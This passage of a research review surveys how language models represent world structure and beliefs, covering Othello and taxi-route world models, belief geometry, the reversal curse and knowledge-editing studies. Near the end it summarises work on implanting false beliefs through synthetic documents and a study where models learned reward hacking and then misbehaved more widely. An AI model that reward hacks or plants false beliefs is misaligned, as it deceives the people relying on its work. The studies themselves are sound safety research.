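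Examples can sometimes convey a concept that has no name. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (*PNAS*, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the activations of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, for directions that distinguished the lines of play it chose from weaker alternatives. They kept the directions that another network could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Four leading grandmasters solved puzzles based on these concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four then did better on new puzzles.

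With only four grandmasters, it is hard to tell whether they learned the concepts or got used to AlphaZero's style. If they did learn the concepts, the result is encouraging, but it provides very little that could be recorded in an ontology. In terms of formal concept analysis, the grandmasters saw some of a concept's objects and had to work out the shared attributes themselves.

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose creating words that our vocabulary lacks in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They add a new token to a language model and train only its vector until using the word in a prompt produces the intended behaviour. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain such words. They tested each explanation by replacing the word with it in a prompt and checking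 whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations worked even though people would see no connection between them and the behaviour.

The researchers chose the meanings of most of these words beforehand, such as flattery or short answers, so they could check the explanations against a human description. The same training could assign a word to a feature that nobody understands. Researchers could still put the explanation in a prompt to test whether it changes the model's behaviour in the right way, but it might not help people understand the concept.

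## Models trained on worlds whose structure is known

Researchers who extract a hierarchy of concepts from a large language model can compare it with WordNet, but nobody has a full description of the world behind the model's training text. One way around this is to train a small model on a world whose structure is known, for example by using only the moves of a board game. The researchers then know every rule and every possible state, so they can check an extracted structure item by item.

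Such experiments can show that learning to predict the next token is sometimes enough to produce an internal representation of the world the tokens describe. They can also expose unreliable tests, because a test that gives wrong results where the answer is known shouldn't be trusted much elsewhere. They can't show that a large language model has a similar representation of animals or tax law. A game has a few exact rules and the model is trained on millions of examples, while ordinary text mentions many things only once and describes some of them falsely. A small model may also have more capacity than its game requires, which would let it memorise many special cases.

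### A board read from the moves

In the game of Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was given as a list of squares, without a board or rules. Training reduced the share of the model's top predictions that were illegal moves from 93.29% to 0.01%. Memorization can't explain this, because a model trained without any of the games that open on square C5, about a quarter of the possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

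Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the board from the activations. A small neural network probe misclassified 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained model. To test whether the model used this board, they adjusted the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. They then checked the model's top moves against the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach, so the model wasn't simply reproducing moves from similar games.

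The first linear probes had error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the probes were trained to label discs "black" or "white". The model represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of whoever moves next, so a black disc switches category every turn. A linear probe trained with "mine" and "yours" labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for "black" and "white". Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations also changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier, more complicated method.

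The model represented the board accurately, but in categories that the first researchers had not thought to look for. Someone trying to extract the model's ontology without knowing the board's true state could easily have concluded that the model had no simple representation of the board.

### One rule or hundreds

The model seems to use many local rules for trapping discs, whereas a person can state one rule and apply it anywhere on the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work that found neurons that each recognise particular patterns making a particular move legal, and confirmed their role by intervention. Another neuron, which helps track the discs, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the model towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The neuron does not respond to the same arrangement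 elsewhere on the board, but it does respond in some cases where B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

The 2025 paper automates the search for such neurons by fitting each neuron's activity with a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Local rules would explain this too, perhaps because simpler clues are enough when few squares are empty. Changing the represented board still changed the model's moves at this stage, so the model seems to use both the simpler clues and the board.

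An auditor who extracted the general rule from this model would predict nearly all its moves correctly. But the rule would misdescribe how the model works and would not predict the rare errors that occur when the local rules conflict.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the study with seven models, including newer architectures such as Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found further support for the basic finding about the board. However, these models learned Othello from lists of moves, so the result provides little evidence about the worlds they learn from ordinary text.

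### Two routes to the same corner

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of directions such as "north, north-west, east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from slight variations on them that imitated changes in traffic, and a third from random walks.

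All three chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to explain why this is weak evidence of a good map. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

A stricter test uses longer continuations. Let L(s) be the set of continuations that a model accepts after route s, meaning that it gives each step a probability above 1%. If routes s₁ and s₂ lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, then a model with a coherent map should satisfy

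L(s₁) = L(s₂)

How the taxi got there makes no difference to which streets it can take next. If the routes end at different places, the two sets should differ in the ways that the real map implies. Vafa and colleagues scored both requirements from 0 to 1, and also tested what happened when they replaced some of the model's turns with other legal ones, like detours:

| Routes in training | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart | Valid rides, no detours | Valid rides, 10% of turns replaced |
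|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with variations | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

They then drew the map that best fit each model's directions, adding false streets only when a ride could not follow the real ones. Even for the model trained on random walks, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Occasional random errors could not explain this, because when the researchers put random errors into correct directions at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

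They found a similar gap in large language models using a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated two sets of clues the same way when both left the same seating arrangements possible. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is poor evidence about current models, but the test would be easy to repeat.

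### A good map with an unreliable "you are here"

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the model trained on random walks and found a much better map than its directions had suggested. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could tell from these activations with at least 90% accuracy when the taxi was there. They also found strong evidence that the map includes the streets between intersections. Given the activations at one intersection and a legal move, a probe identified the next intersection 89.2% of the time.

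To test whether the model used the map, Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the vector for the taxi's current intersection from the activations and added the vector for another intersection near the destination. In 93.0% of 200 cases, the model then chose the correct turn for the new position. Vectors for random intersections produced that turn in only 8.0% of cases. The model also has what they call a goal compass, a circular representation of the direction to the destination. Without it, the turns stay legal but the taxi rarely reaches distant places.

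The errors occur mostly because the model loses track of its position. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activation space, so their vectors overlap. When a ride has already been long and the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for another intersection can exceed it. The model then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Training included almost no long rides that were still far from the destination, but the 2024 tests included many.

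Even the test with two routes partly measured this problem. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes and could read the correct shared intersection from the activations after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed. In those 94 pairs, the model lost track of the position only after leaving that intersection. Strengthening the signal for the true position after each move raised the test score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of rides without illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%. The score is still well below 1, so either this repair is too crude or the model has other faults.

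The original conclusion needs correcting for the model trained on random walks, but it still largely holds for the other two, whose activations reliably identified only 13% and 17% of the intersections. The tangled map that Vafa and colleagues drew represents the model's internal map poorly, but it is still useful for predicting where the model will make errors.

Changing how a model is trained can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, which produced a more coherent map. In the comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, a model trained this way encoded 94.8% of the streets, compared with 81.9% for a model of the same size with ordinary training. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several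 turns at once improved how the model treated routes to the same place, even when it was trained on shortest routes.

### Orbits without gravity

A map records where things are, but a scientific theory also explains why they move. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer could get from one to the other. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. Then they trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this is

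F = G × m₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that already represented the relevant quantities should have needed few examples. Instead, its forces were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't even mention distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

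This comparison was uneven because only the comparison model was given the planets' masses. The transformer had little chance of working them out from the planets' positions, since a light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same orbit. That could explain some of the errors, but not why distance had no effect in some of the formulas.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant bins, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, which is a serious handicap when learning a law that depends on distance.

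Liu and colleagues gave their models ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from growing. What the models learned then depended on how far back they could look:

| Positions the model could see | Fit of a linear probe for force (R²) | Fit of a linear probe for the shape of the orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

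An R² of 1 means a perfect fit. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's speed and direction, so a model given only two has to calculate how the sun's gravity will bend the planet's path, as Newton did. A model given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve, as Kepler did. The model that fit an ellipse also made better long-range predictions.

Both descriptions of the orbits are correct, so the same data can lead to different but accurate ontologies. However, Liu and colleagues used an easier world, in which the sun's mass never varied and its pull depended only on distance. The probes also show only that the models encoded forces. To answer the 2025 study fully, Liu and colleagues would have to show that a model that encodes these forces can apply them to new tasks.

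In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also trained Othello models further to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong but usually allowed exactly the same moves as the true ones. They concluded that the models tend to group positions by which moves are legal next. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi model, which gives similar vectors to intersections with the same legal turns but can still tell them apart. The grouping helps because a model that confuses two such intersections still predicts a legal turn. A category such as "intersections where one can go north or east" is therefore useful for predicting turns, although few people would include it in an ontology of Manhattan.

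Other systems can also perform well despite having a poor model of the world. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) that agents trained on images of simple physical tasks, such as balancing a pole, could succeed even though their internal predictions soon went wrong.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

An Othello player can see the whole board, but most real situations leave some things uncertain. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studied how a model represents that uncertainty. One of its examples is a machine that cycles through three hidden states in a fixed order. The machine prints 0 in the first state, 1 in the second, and either with equal probability in the third.

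Suppose an observer knows how the machine works but not which state it is in. Each state then starts with a probability of 1/3. After each symbol x, an ideal observer updates these probabilities as follows:

new b(j) = Σᵢ b(i) × Pr(x, j | i) ÷ Pr(x)

Here b(i) is the old probability of state i, Pr(x, j | i) is the chance that the machine in state i prints x and moves to state j, and Pr(x) is the overall chance of seeing x. If the first symbol is 1, the machine can't have been in the first state. It was twice as likely to have been in the second as in the third, because the third prints 1 only half the time. The machine has since moved on by one state, so the observer now gives the third state a probability of 2/3 and the first state 1/3. A few other sequences give:

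| Symbols seen | First state (prints 0) | Second state (prints 1) | Third state (random) | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The observer expects 0 and 1 equally after "1, 0" and after "0, 1", but for different reasons. After "1, 0" the observer doesn't know the state, while after "0, 1" it knows the state but the next symbol is random. A model that stored only its prediction of the next symbol would lose this difference.

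Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty about one state and the centre for complete ignorance. For some machines, the points that an ideal observer's probabilities can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of such a machine with three states, then used linear regression to look for the ideal observer's probabilities in the model's 64-dimensional activations. The probabilities recovered from the activations closely reproduced the fractal.

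A flexible enough method can find almost any shape in 64 dimensions, so the result needs controls. The fractal appeared gradually during training. It remained when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they kept the same set of points but assigned them to the wrong sequences, the regression placed everything near the centre of the triangle.

They also tested whether the activations contain more than the next prediction, using another machine that prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer can have 36 different beliefs about this machine, many of which give the same next prediction. Distances between activations closely matched distances between these beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in the next prediction much less well (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared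 only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

This is the most literal case of epistemic structure yet found inside a network. The activations encode which states are possible, how probable each one is, and how new evidence changes the probabilities. They don't encode the grounds for a belief in the same way, because different sequences that justify the same belief lead to the same point in the triangle. The evidence also comes only from reading activations. Researchers could show more directly that the model uses the point by moving it and checking the predictions, with an intervention like those in the Othello studies.

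The experiment is much harder to repeat with a large language model, because the regression requires the ideal observer's belief for every text, and nobody knows the hidden states behind English. Researchers can instead describe a small world in the prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and read the spatial relation almost perfectly from directions in its activations. They also report that the model used these directions when it answered.

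If the model had a tidy internal space, "above" and "below" would be exact opposites. In the full activations of a late layer, they were 63° from opposite, and the gap shrank to 12° only after the researchers reduced the data to its main dimensions. A probe could also succeed just by detecting the word "above". Describing a chain of objects and testing for a relation that the text never states could rule this out.

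### Facts stored in separate documents

A model represents the taxi's position and the observer's probabilities only while it processes a sequence. Knowledge in its weights persists, but a model that has learned a fact in one form may not be able to use it in another. Researchers can test this with invented facts, which the model can't have seen before the experiment.

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements that a certain person had directed a certain film. The models could describe the film when given the person's name, but when asked who had directed the film, they were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. This failure, called the reversal curse, affects facts in the weights, since models can easily reverse a statement that appears in the prompt. It persisted in 2025, as GPT-4.1's missing spouses show. A program can look up a triple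 from either end, so writing a model's knowledge as triples can make that knowledge look more usable than it is.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li studied a more basic problem the same year, using biographies of 100,000 invented people. They trained a model on the biographies, taught it to answer questions about half of the people, and tested it on the other half. When each person had only one biography, the model could memorize the text and still fail most of the questions. When each person had several versions, with different wording and sentence order, it answered nearly all the questions correctly.

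Probes suggested a reason for this difference. When the model had been trained on varied versions of each biography, its activations already encoded a person's details by the time it read the name. After training on a single version, many details became readable only further into the biography, as if the model had to recite the earlier sentences to reach them, and a question about someone's employer doesn't supply those sentences.

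Large models learn from far more varied text, but Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 still store facts they can't easily retrieve. The study doesn't show whether a lack of varied wording was the cause, though this is plausible for obscure facts, which appear less often on the web.

In *EpiK-Eval*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can combine facts from different documents. They wrote 1,800 short stories and trained one copy of each model on whole stories, such as a list of the days Tom went fishing or hiking. They trained a second copy on the same stories with each sentence as a separate document, under a title such as "Tom's Vacation, Part 2/3". Both copies then had to write out the whole story and answer a question about it, such as how many times Tom went fishing.

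Every model did worse and made up more details when it had learned the sentences separately. Most of the decline was in recalling the story. When a model recalled all the sentences correctly, it reasoned about them roughly as well as the copy trained on whole stories, so the problem seems to be in gathering the facts rather than drawing conclusions from them. The scoring was strict, since one wrong word in the story made the whole answer wrong. Each story also had only one version, which Allen-Zhu and Li had found to be a bad way to teach facts.

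Prato and colleagues suspect that the usual training objectives are at fault, but the largest models they tested had only about 3 billion parameters. Larger models can sometimes do better. In 2024, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 further on documents that each gave the distance between the same unnamed city and a known one. The models could often say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, but they did this unreliably, especially the smaller model and when the patterns were more complicated. We can no longer conclude that language models keep facts from separate documents apart, but we still can't assume that a model has connected two facts just because it can state both.

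## Changing one belief and measuring what follows

Researchers can test whether a model has connected two facts by changing one and checking whether the other changes. If the model's beliefs form a structure, changing one should change those that depend on it and leave the rest alone. Researchers have to check both dependent and unrelated beliefs. If they checked only the dependent ones, a change that disrupted everything could look successful. If they checked only the unrelated ones, a change that affected just a single sentence could look successful too.

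### Quine's web of belief

The philosopher W. V. Quine compared a person's beliefs to a web, with observations at the edge and logic, mathematics and general science near the centre. Experience tests many of these beliefs at once, because a theory makes predictions only when combined with other assumptions. If a prediction fails, the theory or one of the assumptions must be false, but we can't tell which by logic alone.

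In Quine's view, people can revise any belief but are reluctant to revise the central ones. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, use Uranus as an example. Its orbit didn't match what Newton's laws predicted, but astronomers kept the laws and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, which led them to Neptune. Giving up Newton's laws would have forced changes throughout physics.

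In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) call a belief central to the extent that giving it up would force revisions to other beliefs. A belief can be certain without being central. Most people, for example, are certain what they had for breakfast, but almost nothing else they believe depends on it.

### Do models protect central beliefs?

Kim and Thorne tested nine models on 1,709 scientific facts. They paired each fact with an observation that seemed to contradict it, such as a young amphibian living on land when young amphibians are supposed to live in water. There were three tasks:

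- Abduction: choose the better explanation, either that young amphibians do not live in water or that special conditions, such as food on land, explain this case.
- Revision: choose which statement to revise, either the general fact or a statement that there were no special conditions.
- Argument generation: read the fact and the observation, and write a conclusion.

The table shows how often some of the models protected the general fact:

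| Model | Abduction | Revision | Argument generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Base | 61.0% | 81.3% | 6.0% |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 83.1% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.1% | 47.6% | 51.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.7% | 23.2% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 15.6% | 32.5% |

Five people also did the revision task on a sample of 100 items, and three protected the general fact more than half the time. Kim and Thorne conclude that the models' knowledge is only partly holistic, in the sense of Quine's web.

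The results may reflect the tasks more than the models' beliefs. GPT-4 protected the same facts five times as often in one task as in another, and the revision task is easy to misread because protecting a fact means revising a statement that something is absent. Many of the facts also aren't central. One of the paper's examples is "sharks live in oceans", challenged by a shark in a freshwater lake. Some sharks do enter lakes, and accepting this would change little else in biology.

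Sokol and colleagues chose propositions that more of our other beliefs depend on, such as 2 + 2 = 4, the shape of the Earth and evolution. They pressured 16 models for 20 turns without offering any evidence against the propositions. In some turns they appealed to friendship, and in others they argued that a model can't be sure of anything it learned from training data. Every model eventually gave way, either by endorsing a falsehood or by suspending judgement. The models from February 2026, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to friendship better than those from October 2025 but were still vulnerable to the philosophical arguments.

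This was a very strict test, since giving way at any turn in any of five runs counted as a failure. Sokol and colleagues didn't test less central beliefs for comparison, so a model could fail even if its central beliefs were much harder to change than its others. They also can't rule out that the models were role-playing rather than changing their beliefs. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. The change had spread to related claims, but the same would happen if the model were writing a story about a flat Earth.

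### Rewriting a fact in the weights

Changing a model's weights gives researchers a more lasting change to study. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an influential method called ROME, which works roughly as follows:

1. Find where the model recalls the fact. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's name so that the model tended to lose the answer, and then restored one activation at a time. Activations in the middle layers at the last token of the name did a lot to bring back the answer, mainly through the MLPs.
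2. Record the key k, the average input to one of the MLP's weight matrices, W, when the model reads the subject's name.
3. Search for a value v, an output of that matrix that makes the model give the new answer.
4. Change the matrix so that it turns k into v:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and Λ is proportional to the difference between v and the old output, Wk. The change affects other inputs only to the extent that they resemble k, after adjusting for C. This protects unrelated subjects, but the method has no step for deriving what follows from the new fact.

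On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. However, the edits work in only one direction, a limit that resembles the reversal curse. Researchers still disagree about whether MLPs store facts, but they can use an edit to test for consequences even if the theory behind it is wrong.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced a benchmark called RippleEdits, which has six kinds of check. If someone edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, five of them would look like this:

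| What the check covers | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Other names | Where is the Tour Eiffel? | Rome |
| Logical consequences | Which country is the tower in? | Italy |
| Facts about the new city | Which river runs through the tower's city? | the Tiber |
| Facts that lead to the tower | Where is the tower named after Gustave Eiffel? | Rome |
| Other properties of the tower | How tall is it? | about 330 metres, as before |

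The sixth check covers relations with several right answers. For example, adding a brother to someone's siblings should not remove their sister. Earlier benchmarks already checked that an edit leaves facts about other subjects unchanged, such as the Louvre being in Paris.

Cohen and colleagues tested only successful edits, and only on related facts the model had known beforehand, yet the methods that change weights averaged only 38–66% across the checks. The edits nearly always carried over to other names for the subject but often failed other checks. After ROME edits, GPT-2 got 26.5% of the logical consequences right and about 38% of the questions that combined the new fact with another. It also preserved only 37.6% of the subject's other properties, which should not have changed.

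When ROME failed a check, the model gave its old answer in only about 20–27% of cases. It usually gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, or a vague one such as "unknown". If each fact were stored separately, the model should have given its old answer much more often.

Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and started the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On LLaMA 7B, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model could therefore work out many consequences of a new fact when it was in the prompt, but editing the weights did not make use of that ability. Prompting does not fully solve the problem, however. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that both kinds of edit usually succeeded on the fact itself but did much worse on questions that required several steps, especially in smaller models.

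Some of the spread may come from association rather than logic. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that ripple effects come mainly from correlations between facts in a model's internal space. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compared a model's features before and after the Eiffel Tower edit and found that features for Roman history, mythology and the Church appeared, while those for French history disappeared. This could happen because the model inferred the consequences of the move, or because the word "Rome" activates features associated with Rome. The same doubt applies to the earlier test in which pushing a city towards another country also changed its continent.

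### What should the model believe after an edit?

Moving the tower raises some questions that have no right answer. The Champ de Mars is the park beside the tower in Paris. In a sample pair of texts from *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), one passage places the tower in Rome and the other places the Champ de Mars in Paris, "near the Eiffel Tower". A model could make the passages consistent by moving the park or by denying that the tower is next to it. It would also have to treat the tower as either moved to Rome or always there, and the edit doesn't specify which.

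Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that such gaps are common and that editing has no clear standard of correct revision. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, Canadian or something else. The right revision also depends on the model's other beliefs and on who made the claim, but edits usually don't specify a source. If a model imitates many authors, it is also unclear whose beliefs an edit changes.

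Hase and colleagues therefore built an artificial world with a definite standard. They trained a small transformer on sentences about 100,000 facts, in which some properties made others more likely. For example, where people studied affected what they did for a living. An ideal reasoner would calculate the probability of an occupation as

Pr(occupation | person) = Σ Pr(occupation | school) × Pr(school | person)

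where the sum runs over all schools. Suppose 80% of school A's graduates are architects but only 10% of school B's. Someone who almost certainly went to A has about an 80% chance of being an architect. If an edit moves that person to B, the chance should fall to about 10%.

The edits always changed the targeted answer, but when an edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. The model could do well in training by memorising each person's occupation, so it may never have learned that schools and occupations are connected. If so, an edit to one could not be expected to change the other. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

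### When one of two reasons disappears

Abe had an independent reason to believe that dolphins nurse their young, so he kept that belief when he stopped believing that they are mammals. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether ten open models would do the same with facts in a prompt. In the simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if there was none, the one with the highest score. The researchers gave candidate B priority, and all the models chose B. Then they withdrew B's priority and asked again.

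The models correctly switched 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score, but correctly kept B only 46.7% of the time when B had the highest score. Writing out brief reasoning raised the rate of correctly keeping B to 74.5%. The models showed the same weakness on two logic benchmarks, but on a task about tracking where things are, the models that answered directly were slightly better at keeping a conclusion than at changing it.

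Some of the written reasoning excluded B from the competition altogether, as if losing priority meant disqualification. So the models may have misunderstood the withdrawal, not just forgotten the other reason. Either way, an auditor can't conclude that a belief had only one reason behind it just because the model drops the belief when that reason is withdrawn.

### Beliefs implanted with documents

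People rarely learn an important fact from one isolated sentence. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers train a model on thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat a false claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this with persuasive prompts and with AlphaEdit, a more recent method for editing weights. They implanted 24 false facts, usually in Llama 3.3 70B, and measured how deeply the model believed them in three ways:

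- Generality: does the model use the fact in related tasks? If it believes that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, does this affect its code for a smart oven or its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs?
- Robustness: does the belief survive when the model is told to doubt what it was taught, or when another model argues against it?
- Internal resemblance: do the activations for the false fact look like those for true statements?

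AlphaEdit did badly on all three tests. Claims given in prompts affected related tasks, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. Beliefs implanted with documents usually passed all three tests, and giving the model more time to think barely weakened them. The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

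Ordinary probes for truth classified most facts implanted with documents as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model to look for any linear difference between the implanted falsehoods and true statements:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | no |
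| Earlier event | Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | in two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane | yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | yes |

A detectable difference doesn't prove disbelief, because the probe may have responded to words of surprise, which were more common in the invented documents than in ordinary text.

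These are the best results for propagation, but they may overstate how much the models inferred. The researchers wrote the documents from a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, including some of its implications, so a model could have learned some of those implications from the documents instead of inferring them. This is less likely for remote consequences, such as the effect of the false gravity law on how likely a model thinks it is that planets will be found around other stars.

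*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) later found limits that these tests had missed. It studied reward hacking, in which a model passes a test without doing the task. Learning to reward hack can make a model misbehave more widely. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws, and the model passed the usual tests of belief. They then taught it to reward hack. A short instruction with a similar message had prevented wider misbehaviour, but the documents did not. Models trained on the documents scored 0.37–0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25–0.36 for models given neither the documents nor the instruction.

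Other documents, which linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, did lead models to adopt those views after they learned to reward hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association but do not easily override an old one. The belief they studied was partly a value judgement, so the result may not apply to plain facts such as baking temperatures.

Implanting a belief can also damage unrelated ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training models on documents about one false fact made them worse at telling real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts, though their scores on three general benchmarks barely changed. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites other studies in which such training reduced models' abilities and made their preferences less coherent.

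Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document stated its fact at the top, so that the model would learn to accept any fact placed there. After training on 10,000 facts, the model treated new facts as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training. This method did less harm to the model's ability to tell what was real than implanting facts one at a time, but the resulting beliefs were weaker when challenged.

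### Belief graphs around a model

Another approach keeps the weights fixed and records the model's beliefs outside it. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stored a model's yes-or-no answers about animals and plants, with its confidence in each, and connected them with rules such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". A constraint solver then searched for the smallest change to the answers, weighted by confidence, that would make them fit the rules.

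Suppose a model believes with confidence 0.9 that a swallow is a bird and with confidence 0.6 that it is a fish. Keeping both beliefs breaks a rule with a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.9 for changing the first answer and 0.6 for changing the second, so the solver changes the second. The system can also include the corrected belief in later questions. The model had answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly once the prompt included "Swallows are not fish".

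They measured consistency as

consistency = 1 − (number of rules broken ÷ number of rules that apply)

Both consistency and accuracy improved. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) describes a later system, REFLEX, that raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points, to about 96%, while accuracy stayed about the same. Gains in consistency are expected from a solver designed to remove contradictions.

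Kassner and colleagues attribute the beliefs in the repaired graph to the overall system rather than to the model alone. The solver can change the stored answer about swallows, but someone who asks the model directly, without the reminder, will still get the answer that swallows have gills. In BeliefBank, even the links came from outside the model, because the researchers took the rules from existing databases of concepts. As with ExactLearner+LLM, an auditor should also keep the answers that the solver overrules.

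### Between a web and a list

In these experiments, the models seem to have a patchy web of beliefs, in which some links work like inferences and others are only associations. Weight edits disturb related facts too often for the beliefs to be a list of separate items, and documents can change a model's estimates about things several steps away. But the changes also miss many clear consequences and damage facts that should stay the same, which does not fit a tightly connected web.

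A model's beliefs could form a web even if an edit to one of them fails to propagate. ROME edits one weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer, which is very different from the model learning that the old answer was wrong. The model may also have learned the consequences of the old answer separately. For example, it has read many times that the Eiffel Tower is in France, so it could keep that belief after an edit to the tower's city, even if it can infer countries from cities.

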